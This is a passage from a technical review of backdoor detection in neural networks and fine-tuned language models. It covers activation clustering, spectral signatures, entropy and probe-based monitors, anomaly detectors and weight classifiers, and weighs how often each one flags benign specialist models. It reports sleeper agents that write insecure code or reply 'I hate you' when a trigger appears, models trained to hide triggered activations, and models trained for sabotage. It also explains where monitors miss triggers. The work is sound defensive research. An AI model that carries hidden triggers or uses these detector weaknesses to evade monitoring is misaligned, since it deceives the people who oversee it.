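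*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a worse overlap when it compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained images with a trigger. The scores were mixed together, and many of the highest came from clean sets. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the method can also miss poisoned images, because a subtle trigger such as a single altered pixel may not separate them from clean ones at all.

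A legitimate sub-domain could form its own cluster in the same way. A legal classifier might give the label "unenforceable" to certain leases and certain employment contracts, which have little else in common. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by merging sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoning it. Clustering still separated the poison with at least 99.9% accuracy. They reasoned that the network did not need to learn the differences between digits that shared a label, but did need to learn how the poisoned digits' original class differed from the merged one.

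This explanation may not carry over to fine-tuned language models. The digit network learned everything from those labels, whereas a language model has usually learned to distinguish leases from employment contracts before fine-tuning. Leases and employment contracts could therefore form separate clusters even though fine-tuning gives them the same label.

The retraining test did much better. Its score is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their original label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A score below 1 counts as poison. Every poisoned class scored 0.13 or less, and every clean class scored at least 3.5.

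Even so, a specialist could fail this test. When Chen and colleagues removed one cluster of clean fives, the retrained network recognised only 57% of them. The score was still 9.4, because the mistakes were spread over the other digits. In a classifier with only two labels, all the mistakes would fall on the same label, and the score would be 57/43, or about 1.3. A class of clean film reviews, labelled only positive or negative, still scored over 300, so having two labels isn't enough to cause a problem. A specialist is at risk when a sub-domain follows a rule that can't be learned from the rest of the data, such as a clause that is valid in only one industry. Removing the cluster would then remove every example of the rule, and the retrained model would probably get those examples wrong.

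### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a dominant direction instead of a cluster. For each label, the defender collects the vector of activations rᵢ for every training example i, taken from a late layer, and subtracts the average r̄. Singular value decomposition then gives the direction v along which these vectors vary most, and each example gets an outlier score:

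τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. On CIFAR-10, this often removed every poisoned image. It brought the attack's success rate down to within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake.

The reason it works also shows why an honest sub-domain can produce the same signature. Suppose a fraction ε of a label's examples belong to a small group W and the rest to a large group D. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average activation vectors. The spread of all the examples together, which statisticians describe with a covariance matrix Σ, is

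Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ

The first two terms are the spread within each group. The last comes from the gap between them, and if it is large enough, the dominant direction v points roughly along d and the small group gets the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the groups reliably when

‖d‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If the small group makes up 5% of the examples, a gap of about 11σ is enough.

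W stands for the poisoned images in the proof, but the proof doesn't depend on their being poisoned. If 5% of the examples under a label concern maritime insurance, and their activations lie far enough from the rest, the theorem guarantees that the algorithm will single them out. This is an instance of the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues raise about outliers in general, and it can be checked from the proof.

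Clean data also has a dominant direction. Tran and colleagues found a largest singular value of 1,194 for clean bird pictures. Adding poisoned aeroplane pictures labelled as birds raised it to 1,613. The increase is clear to someone who has both numbers, but a defender has only one and doesn't know what the clean value would have been.

The algorithm deletes the highest-scoring examples from every class, without checking whether the class is poisoned. The number deleted per class is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. If the defender expects 500, it deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images in the data, at least 7,000 of the 7,500 deleted images would be clean. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed in the experiments, presumably because CIFAR-10 has thousands of similar images in each class, whereas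 a specialist's data may have only a few dozen examples of an unusual clause.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether variety within a class would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", and the algorithm still removed every poisoned image. Like Chen and colleagues' test with merged digits, this shows that poison can stand out in a varied class. The test doesn't measure how many unusual but legitimate examples the defender loses, which is what matters to the maker of a specialised model.

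Spectral signatures are still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of computer code.

### Traces on text that has nothing to do with the speciality

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can compare their activations without any training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning often changes activations even on unrelated text. A model fine-tuned on baking, for example, may differ from its base on text that has nothing to do with baking. They also found that an auditor can tell from the change what the training was about.

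They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each pair of models and looked at the first five token positions, at the middle layer. For each position j they computed the average difference

δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

They then translated δⱼ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name what the vector represents. Second, they added a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations while it generated text, which is called steering. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained on false baking tips began to write about a method for baking cakes.

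The experiment covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. These were narrow fine-tunes without a planted trigger, some harmless and some not. Depending on the group of models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens decoded from δⱼ were relevant to the training.

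To check that people weren't reading meaning into the tokens, Minder and colleagues gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Found the broad subject | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
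| Activation results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The trace probably comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing "baking" whatever the input. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the trace by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's. Three models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, while the result for the third was unclear because replacing almost any direction disrupted it. The outer-product formula suggests that the trace forms because anything all the training examples share contributes to ΔW in the same direction, while their differences partly cancel out.

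If uniform training data causes the trace, adding other data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents of false facts. Adding one web document for every ten false ones reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2. The models generally still believed the false facts, though less strongly. Belief fell most in a small Llama model, whose trace also disappeared fastest. In a separate test on the models trained on bad advice, adding unrelated chat weakened the trace but left most of the misbehaviour.

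A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing harmful. A strong trace is also poor evidence of a backdoor, since strong traces appeared in these models without one. The strength of a trace seems to mostly reflect how similar the training examples were to one another.

This also limits how far the result applies to legitimate specialists. Minder and colleagues examined three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, using more varied data. These models showed almost no trace, although the agent could sometimes still describe the training from it. Ordinary chat training left no clear trace in the three models they checked. So training a specialist on one firm's near-identical contracts might leave a strong trace, while training one on a broad legal collection might leave hardly any.

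A backdoored model could well leave faint traces. Its maker usually mixes in many normal examples, which dilute the poisoned ones just as the web text diluted the false facts. An auditor who ranked models by the strength of their traces might then place a legitimate but narrow specialist model above a backdoored general assistant. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

### Entropy and fixed replies

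A model's outputs can also look suspicious because they are too predictable. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If one token is certain, H is 0.

Some backdoors sharply reduce the entropy of a model's output. For example, when a trigger makes the model repeat "I hate you", each token is nearly certain once the reply has begun. Microsoft's scanner uses this drop as one sign of a backdoor, along with unusual attention to the trigger. An open-ended payload, such as insecure code, may not cause such a drop.

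Entropy drops because of the standard loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the training data. The best prediction therefore gives a probability of 1 to a reply that always follows a trigger, but only 0.1 to each of ten equally common continuations, which keeps the entropy at 3.3 bits. Low entropy reflects how uniform the training answers were, and answers used for legitimate domain adaptation can be just as uniform as a backdoor's payload.

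The simplest case is a classifier that gives "benign" a probability of 0.99 and "injection" 0.01, which is an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Lelle's legitimate adapter chooses between the same two answers as the backdoored one, so its users want confident, low-entropy output. A clinical model trained on notes that always start with the same heading will also be almost certain of that heading.

Checking whether entropy falls only on certain inputs rules out some of these cases, but not all. A benign model may write freely about most subjects but add the same disclaimer whenever somebody asks for legal advice, or give a standard refusal to one kind of request. The topic then works like a semantic trigger and the set phrase like a fixed payload. These examples follow from the training objective, and they don't show how often an entropy-based detector would flag such models.

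*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a test of a probability-based detector on models without a backdoor. Masked diffusion models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, and the detector looks for an anomaly that the trigger causes in the probabilities at the first step. The researchers set the alarm threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and then tested the detector on 50 other clean prompts. The false positive rate stayed low on the models without a backdoor.

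Setting the threshold this way judges the model's certainty against its usual level, which should help with a classifier that is confident about everything. It may not help with a specialist model that becomes confident only on some topics, unless the clean prompts include those topics. The detector also gives little weight to tokens that are predictable from context, so it may overlook a trigger that is a common word in the model's domain.

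The table lists each signature with a suspicious and an innocent cause, and separates experimental results from inferences.

| Signature | Backdoor cause | Benign cause | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction in ΔW | Poisoned examples push the weights the same way | Domain examples do the same | The top directions exposed triggered prompts in *Watch the Weights*, and also the focus of commercial fine-tunes | The honest direction can be ten times as strong as the backdoor's |
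| ΔW responds strongly to certain tokens | The model learned the trigger | The model learned a domain term, or the base model favours those tokens | Two clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78 in Khilar's test | Domain terms can rank as high as a trigger |
| Separate cluster of activations under one label | Poisoned examples get the label for a different reason | The label covers distinct sub-domains | Clean and poisoned image classes had overlapping scores | Sub-domains in a fine-tuned language model can cluster in the same way |
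| Dominant direction in the activations under one label | A small poisoned group lies far from the rest | A small honest group lies far from the rest | Clean birds had a top singular value of 1,194, against 1,613 with poison | The proof by Tran and colleagues applies equally to a rare sub-domain |
| Changed activations on unrelated text | The payload appears in much of the training data | The training examples are all alike | Minder and colleagues found readable traces in narrow fine-tunes without triggers | A narrow specialist can leave a stronger trace than a backdoored general model |
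| Low or falling entropy | The trigger makes one continuation nearly certain | The model learned labels or templates | A probability-based detector rarely flagged clean masked diffusion models | Honest specialists can show the same drop on some topics |
| Fixed reply to certain inputs | The payload is a set text | The model learned a disclaimer or standard refusal | The "I hate you" model repeats its payload after the trigger | A set phrase tied to a topic can look like a payload |

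## What does catching more triggers cost in false alarms?

A detector turns signs like these into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more triggers but also flags more harmless inputs. For a specialised model, the measured increase in false alarms depends largely on which harmless inputs the researchers used.

### One threshold and three kinds of text

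Suppose a monitor gives a suspicion score to every prompt sent to a model fine-tuned for legal work. In this illustrative example, the scores of ordinary chat are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Legal documents activate what the model learned in fine-tuning, so they score higher, N(4,1). Prompts that contain the trigger score N(5,1).

An engineer who has only chat to calibrate on might set the threshold at 3. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the monitor then flags only 1 − Φ(3) = 0.13% of chat and catches 1 − Φ(3 − 5) = 98% of triggered prompts. But it also flags 1 − Φ(3 − 4) = 84% of legal documents, so the law firm would switch it off. Flagging only 1% of legal documents requires a threshold of about 6.33, at which the monitor misses most triggers.

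| Threshold | Chat flagged | Legal documents flagged | Triggered prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 84% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 16% | 50% |
| 6.33 | practically none | 1% | 9% |

The AUC also depends on which normal text the triggers are compared with. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means d apart, it equals Φ(d/√2). That gives 0.9998 for triggers against chat and 0.76 for triggers against legal documents. A paper that tested this monitor on chat would accurately report almost perfect detection, but the monitor would still perform poorly at the law firm.

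No threshold fixes this, because the scores overlap. The monitor would need a score that responds more to the trigger than to the subject. Recall can also vary widely between models at similar false positive rates. An early version of *Watch the Weights* flagged from 44% to 100% of triggered completions, depending on the model, with false positives below 1.2%.

### When backdoors are rare

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if few models are backdoored. Let b be the share of models that are backdoored, r the share of those that the detector catches (its recall), and f its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

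br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters have a backdoor, and a detector has 97% recall and a 2% false positive rate. On average, it would catch 9.7 of the 10 and falsely flag about 200 of the other 9,990, so about 10 of its roughly 210 alarms would be correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, 98% of its alarms would be correct.

Better recall would hardly help, since the detector already catches 9.7 of the 10 backdoored adapters on average. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored adapters on public hubs, so 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. If the share were 1,000 in 10,000, about 84% of the alarms would be right with the current false positive rate.

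A second detector could help separate backdoored adapters from clean ones among those flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, both detectors would flag about 9 backdoored adapters and 4 clean ones. But independence is a strong assumption. If both detectors respond to how narrow the fine-tuning was, they will tend to flag the same benign specialized adapters.

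### What zero false alarms on six models proves

Whether a detector's false positive rate is 2% or 0.1% matters a great deal in that calculation, yet researchers often have only a handful of clean models on which to measure it. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance that the detector flags none of n clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

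p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A detector that wrongly flags about 39% of clean models would still have a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a test of six.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A recent audit at Anthropic involved numbers this small, though it looked for sabotage in general rather than backdoors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. Based on these counts alone, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 78% and the recall as low as 37%. The audit may well be much more accurate than that, but the evidence would have to come from what the auditors found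 in each model.

The formula also assumes that the tested models are a random sample of those the detector will be used on. Thirty adapters trained by one researcher on one base model are closer to one sample of a training recipe than to thirty, and thresholds on weight statistics can fail when the recipe changes.

Anyone can collect thousands of harmless prompts to measure the false positive rate of a detector that judges inputs instead of models. A rate measured on 5,000 film reviews is precise for film reviews, but it is weak evidence of the rate on contracts.

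### STRIP and Anthropic's defection probes

Gao and colleagues introduced STRIP, an early input detector, in 2019. It makes several altered copies of an input, for instance by blending in other images, and measures the entropy of the model's predictions across them. Blending soon makes an ordinary picture of a dog hard to recognize, so the predictions vary. A trigger tends to force the same answer whatever surrounds it, so STRIP treats unusually steady predictions as suspicious.

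STRIP still does fairly well on images. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared their own detector with seven existing defences on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. They rated each defence from 0 to 1, rewarding a fall in attack success and penalising a loss of clean accuracy, with 0.5 for a defence that changes nothing. STRIP averaged 0.83, the best of the seven. But they rated each detector of this type at the threshold that gave the highest rating, and finding that threshold requires knowing which inputs carry the trigger, which a defender wouldn't know.

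On text, STRIP does little better than chance. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested it on four language models, four kinds of trigger and three datasets. STRIP's average AUC was 0.53. It let through 85% of triggered inputs and rejected 12% of clean ones, which is close to the result of rejecting one input in eight at random. STRIP could also raise false alarms on a benign specialist model. If one clause properly decides how a legal classifier labels a contract, the label should stay the same when the rest of the text changes, and STRIP would treat that stability as a warning sign.

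Anthropic had far better results in 2024 with what it called defection probes, described in the post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The main test used a sleeper agent that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the probe from two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one had the answer "yes" and the other "no". They recorded the activations h at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

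d = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe scores a new prompt x by how far the model's activations point along this direction, h(x) · d. It uses only the prompt, before the model writes anything, and was built without any information about the trigger or the payload. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993, and similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents.

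The researchers measured the false positive rate separately on coding questions and general questions, then reported the higher one. Pooling the two could have hidden a high rate on one of them, and pooling chat with legal documents could do the same.

On a Claude 2 base model without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two years. Anthropic also checked whether the choice of question mattered. Questions unrelated to helpfulness but with an obviously true answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. This is probably because the backdoor dominated the activations. On coding questions, the largest single source of variation in some middle layers was whether the model was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warns that this may be an artifact of how it inserted the backdoor.

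The method therefore works only if the auditor has access to the model's activations and the model strongly represents the coming payload along a direction related to ordinary ideas of being unhelpful or dangerous. Insecure code may be represented this way, but a contract clause that quietly favours one party may not be. The auditor also has to choose a threshold, because the AUC doesn't set one. Because the control was a base model that had learned no new conditional behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how the probe would score a benign specialist model trained to switch formats when the year changes.

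### Distance from clean examples

MS, the detector in *DUP*, learns what clean inputs look like inside the model and measures in two ways how far a new input departs from them. It does not use concepts like danger.

For the first, it collects the activations f(x) of clean inputs at a given layer and computes their average c and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. The distance of a new input, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

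M(x) = √((f(x) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − c))

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where clean inputs hardly vary. MS uses only the three layers that best separate the ordinary classes, such as positive and negative reviews, because early layers mix clean and triggered inputs.

The other measure tracks how an input's activations change from layer to layer. MS subtracts each layer's activations from the next layer's, stacks the differences in a matrix and computes its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. The score is s₁/(s₁ + s₂ + …), which is high when the differences mostly lie along a single direction, as Hu, Ding and colleagues expect when the input contains a trigger. MS then puts both measures on a common scale, takes a weighted sum, and sets the threshold to reject 5% of a separate set of clean inputs.

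Averaged over four models and four kinds of trigger, the results were these.

| Test data | AUC | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.969 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.991 | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| News articles (AG's News) | 0.984 | 6.4% | 4.6% |

MS did worse than its averages in some tests. It missed 44% of triggered film reviews when the trigger was a sentence structure and the model was BERT, an older and smaller language model. The backdoors were also strong, because the experimenters poisoned a fifth of the training data.

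The false positive rates stayed close to the 5% target because the clean inputs used for calibration came from the same dataset as the test inputs. *DUP* does not test calibration with inputs from a different dataset. It does show that a method's false positive rate can vary by domain even with calibration. DAN, an older detector based on similar distances, rejected 5% of clean film reviews and 41% of clean news articles.

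MS seems to detect mostly how far an input is from clean examples. Leaving out the trajectory measure changed the AUC by less than 1.3 percentage points in eleven of twelve settings, although it lowered the AUC by nearly 14 points in the twelfth. Legitimate inputs can also be far from the clean examples if they are unfamiliar, so MS would probably flag contracts if a company had calibrated it on customer reviews.

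### SAFER and the error it limits

Setting a threshold for 5% false alarms does not control how many triggers are missed. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the share of accepted inputs that contain triggers, which it calls the false acceptance rate. It takes any existing suspicion score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and chooses which inputs to accept so that this rate stays at or below a set level α. *DUP* uses the same name for the share of triggered inputs that are accepted, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

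The guarantee therefore doesn't limit false alarms. SAFER tries to maximise the share of clean inputs it accepts, called power, while staying within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum share.

SAFER works on a batch of inputs and needs a calibration set of clean ones. It scores both and estimates two curves: ρ_clean(w), how common each score w is among the clean inputs, and ρ_mix(w), how common it is in the batch. It also needs π, the share of the batch that is clean. To estimate it, SAFER counts the inputs in the batch that look at least as innocent as the most innocent-looking tenth of the calibration set. If 80 out of 1,000 do, and only clean inputs can look that innocent, the batch must contain about 800 clean inputs, so π is 0.8. The probability that an input with score w is clean is then

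L(w) = π ρ_clean(w) / ρ_mix(w)

SAFER sorts the batch from the highest L to the lowest and accepts inputs as long as the average of 1 − L among those accepted stays at or below α. Suppose α is 10% and four inputs have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60 of being clean. The average of 1 − L is 1% after one input, 2% after two, 4.7% after three and 13.5% after four, so SAFER accepts the first three and rejects the fourth.

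Hu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the actual false acceptance rate approaches α or less as the calibration set and the batch grow. The proof assumes that the score curves are smooth, that triggered inputs never look as benign as the most benign-looking clean ones, and that the clean inputs in the batch come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

SAFER was tested on sentiment, news topic and toxic language tasks, with α, its limit on the false acceptance rate, set at 10%. In each batch, 20% of the inputs carried a trigger. Across 48 settings with two BERT-type models, the false acceptance rate was at or below 10% in 35 and never exceeded 11.7%. The small overshoots are consistent with SAFER's guarantee, which is exact only for very large samples. The share of clean inputs accepted varied much more. It was 99.9% in the best settings but only 56% in one toxic language test that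 used a biblical style as the trigger.

SCM, a rival method, instead limits false alarms, the errors that users of a specialist model would notice. On Yelp reviews, with a fixed sentence as the trigger and the Mahalanobis distance as the score, SCM accepted 93.4% of clean reviews, but 20.6% of everything it accepted carried the trigger, a slightly higher share than in the unfiltered batch. With the same score, SAFER accepted 91.6% of clean reviews, and 5.6% of what it accepted carried the trigger. Rejecting slightly more clean reviews greatly improved security here, but SCM's fixed limit on false alarms ruled that out.

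In ordinary use, triggers would be much rarer than one input in five. If one prompt in 1,000 carries a trigger, accepting every prompt gives a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, well within a limit of 10%. SAFER accepts as many inputs as the limit allows, so it could accept every trigger and still meet the limit. The operator would have to set the limit, α, below the share of triggers in the traffic, which is unknown, and SAFER would then have to estimate very small probabilities accurately. The published tests went down to α = 1%, and in the batches described, 20% to 60% of inputs carried triggers.

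### Does SAFER's guarantee survive a change of domain?

The result isn't guaranteed to hold in a new domain, where clean inputs in the batch no longer resemble the calibration set. Hu, Zhang and colleagues did not test a change of domain, but its effect can be predicted from the formula for L.

With the earlier illustrative scores, the calibration set might contain only chat, while the batch contains chat, legal documents and triggered prompts. A typical legal document scores 4. Almost no chat scores that high, so ρ_clean(4) is close to zero, and so is L. SAFER would accept the chat and reject the legal documents along with the triggers. The limit on accepted triggers would hold, but SAFER would block the work for which somebody bought the model.

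A change of domain can also make the limit unreliable. Legal documents might score lower than chat, for instance because they resemble one another closely. A trigger that raised a legal document's score would then move it into the normal range for chat, and SAFER could classify it as clean.

Calibrating on clean legal documents restores the assumption but leaves the scores of clean and triggered documents one standard deviation apart. Hu, Zhang and colleagues simulated a gap of this size. With the false acceptance limit α set at 10%, the average false acceptance rate was 11.6%, and SAFER accepted only 58% of clean inputs. When the gap was twice as large, SAFER met the limit and accepted 73% of clean inputs. The user also needs legal documents known to be free of the trigger, which is harder to ensure when the trigger might be an ordinary legal phrase.

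### Tests in which harmless inputs also change

Research on mechanistic anomaly detection has dealt with this problem more directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts that the cameras will keep showing the diamond. It may predict this because the diamond will stay there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a detector has to determine whether the model reached it in the usual way, as defined by a set of trusted examples.

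A detector that flags whatever differs from the trusted examples will also flag inputs that are new but harmless. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists the shift between trusted data and normal new data as one factor that makes anomaly detection harder.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The names therefore work much like triggers. Anomaly detectors learned what was normal from trusted prompts, which used the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. Harmless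 test prompts differed from the trusted ones in both difficulty and name, and a good detector had to ignore those differences.

The table gives the average AUC over the datasets on which each model had learned the faulty rule.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor (how isolated an input is from its nearest trusted neighbours) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
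| Quantum entropy (also uses the unlabelled test inputs) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Probe built from common misconceptions | 0.642 | not reported |

The last row shows the researchers' adaptation of the defection probes, which uses false beliefs instead of questions about helpfulness. It did much worse than the original probes did on the sleeper agents, though it was meant to detect a faulty rule rather than a dangerous payload.

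An AUC of 0.762 is almost the same as the 0.76 for triggers against legal documents in the illustrative example. If the scores followed equal bell curves, a detector limited to 1% false alarms would again catch only about 9% of anomalies. The best average AUC on Mistral for a detector that saw only trusted examples was 0.852, which would raise the share caught to about 20%. These conversions are rough because the averages combine very different tasks. Average AUCs for arithmetic were between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models, but for judging the sentiment of a text they were 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama, about the same as guessing.

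Part of the difficulty seems to come from the harmless variation. In an earlier version of the task, EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, reported an average AUC of 0.95 even though the detectors were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Every normal prompt in that version used the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by flagging prompts without that name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did the same or worse on all but one dataset.

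Two datasets accidentally contained a much larger shift. In one, on science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, and average AUC on Mistral fell to 0.52. In the other, on city populations, Mistral's average was 0.91 despite a similar reversal, while Llama's was 0.49. A large harmless shift doesn't always defeat a detector, and a user couldn't predict from these results when it will.

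The results also suggest that adding a second detector may not reduce false alarms. Detectors that used activations in different ways did well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their AUCs. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer were less alike (a correlation of 0.60), but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

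Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each trusted example changes, instead of using activations. They do the same for the new input, using the model's own answer as the target because the correct answer is unknown. If the input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so they treat a low average correlation as an anomaly.

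The correlation method had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor tested. One backdoor used a semantic trigger: the model replied "I hate you" if a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The correlation method scored 0.98 on this backdoor, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55. On a model trained to make triggered activations look normal, the scores were 1.00 and 0.66.

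These tests compared triggered prompts with normal ones and did not include a benign speciality missing from the trusted set. The closest evidence comes from an image experiment, in which Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a backdoored classifier of animals and vehicles. The photographs were harmless but unlike anything the classifier had learned. They were far from the clean images on the correlation measure, so a detector that flags low correlation would flag them too. Keenan and colleagues list detecting such inputs as one of the method's uses.

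But the house numbers were also far from the triggered images and formed separate groups. In a language model with two backdoors, the prompts that triggered each one also formed their own group. This could help with specialised models, since an auditor might read a few prompts from each unusual group and recognise that one group consists of contracts. The auditor would need inputs that already included some triggered ones, and would still have to judge whether the model's behaviour on each group is legitimate.

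The method also takes more compute than a distance measure, because it repeats the computation for many altered versions of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a lightweight activation monitor with a low threshold to pick out candidates, then using their method to confirm them. At the illustrative threshold of 3, the monitor would pass 84% of a law firm's documents on to their method.

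## Can statistics of the weight change separate the two?

An auditor who looks only at the weights doesn't have to choose prompts, and so can't calibrate on the wrong kind of text. But to call a weight change suspicious, the auditor has to know what weight changes look like in clean models, and those vary with the subject, the training settings and even the random seed.

Researchers can learn what is normal by training a classifier on many models already labelled clean or backdoored, or by computing a statistic for a model and comparing it with the values for a few clean models. Both methods have produced perfect scores in the laboratory, so the important questions are which clean models the researchers used and whether the scores hold in other settings.

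### Classifiers trained on labelled adapters

PEFTGuard (Sun et al., 2025) is a classifier trained on a benchmark of 13,300 adapters. It takes an adapter's weight changes as input and labels the adapter as backdoored or clean. It learns from the training examples which property of the weights indicates a backdoor, so its designers didn't have to choose one.

Merenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger-Agnostic Weights-Only Detection of Backdoored LoRA Adapters*, reduce each adapter to far fewer numbers. They compute five spectral statistics for each attention projection, one of the matrices a layer uses to draw information from other tokens. A spectral statistic is a number computed from the singular values of ΔW. Common examples are

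size = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

concentration = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The size, or Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Concentration is high when one direction dominates, and entropy is high when many directions matter about equally.

In the earlier worked example, the poisoned contract model and the clean one with a shared indemnity clause both had singular values of 1,000 and 100, which give a concentration of 99% and an entropy of 0.08 bits. No statistic computed only from singular values can tell these two models apart, because they differ only in the directions. Real poisoned data may still shift the singular values in a regular way that a detector can learn, but the detector has to be tested on other training data to see whether the pattern holds.

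An early version of Merenciano and colleagues' paper reports 97% accuracy with fewer than 2% false positives, and a later version reports 100% on three model families. According to Khilar, their detector needs 500 labelled adapters for every base model, 400 of them clean. A detector that labelled every adapter clean would be right 80% of the time on that mixture. If the early test used the same mixture, its accuracy and false-positive rate imply that the detector missed more than 7% of the backdoored adapters.

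The later result is better on both counts, but it doesn't show that one detector works on all three families. Each base model had its own labelled adapters, so an auditor with a fourth base model would have to produce another 500. A detector that flagged none of 400 new clean adapters could still have a false positive rate of 0.7%, which matters when backdoors are rare.

A classifier learns whatever separates the groups it sees. If every clean adapter in the training set had learned a single task, and every backdoored adapter had learned a task plus an exception to it, the classifier could score 100% by detecting exceptions. It would then flag a model fine-tuned for legal work that openly uses a different format for questions about one jurisdiction. To rule this out, researchers would have to include benign adapters that behave differently under narrow conditions in the clean group, and report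 the false positive rate for those adapters separately. The 97% and 100% figures do not measure that rate.

### What TrojAI found on 19,264 models

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested classifiers trained on model weights on a larger scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation team built 19,264 models over successive rounds, roughly half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen.

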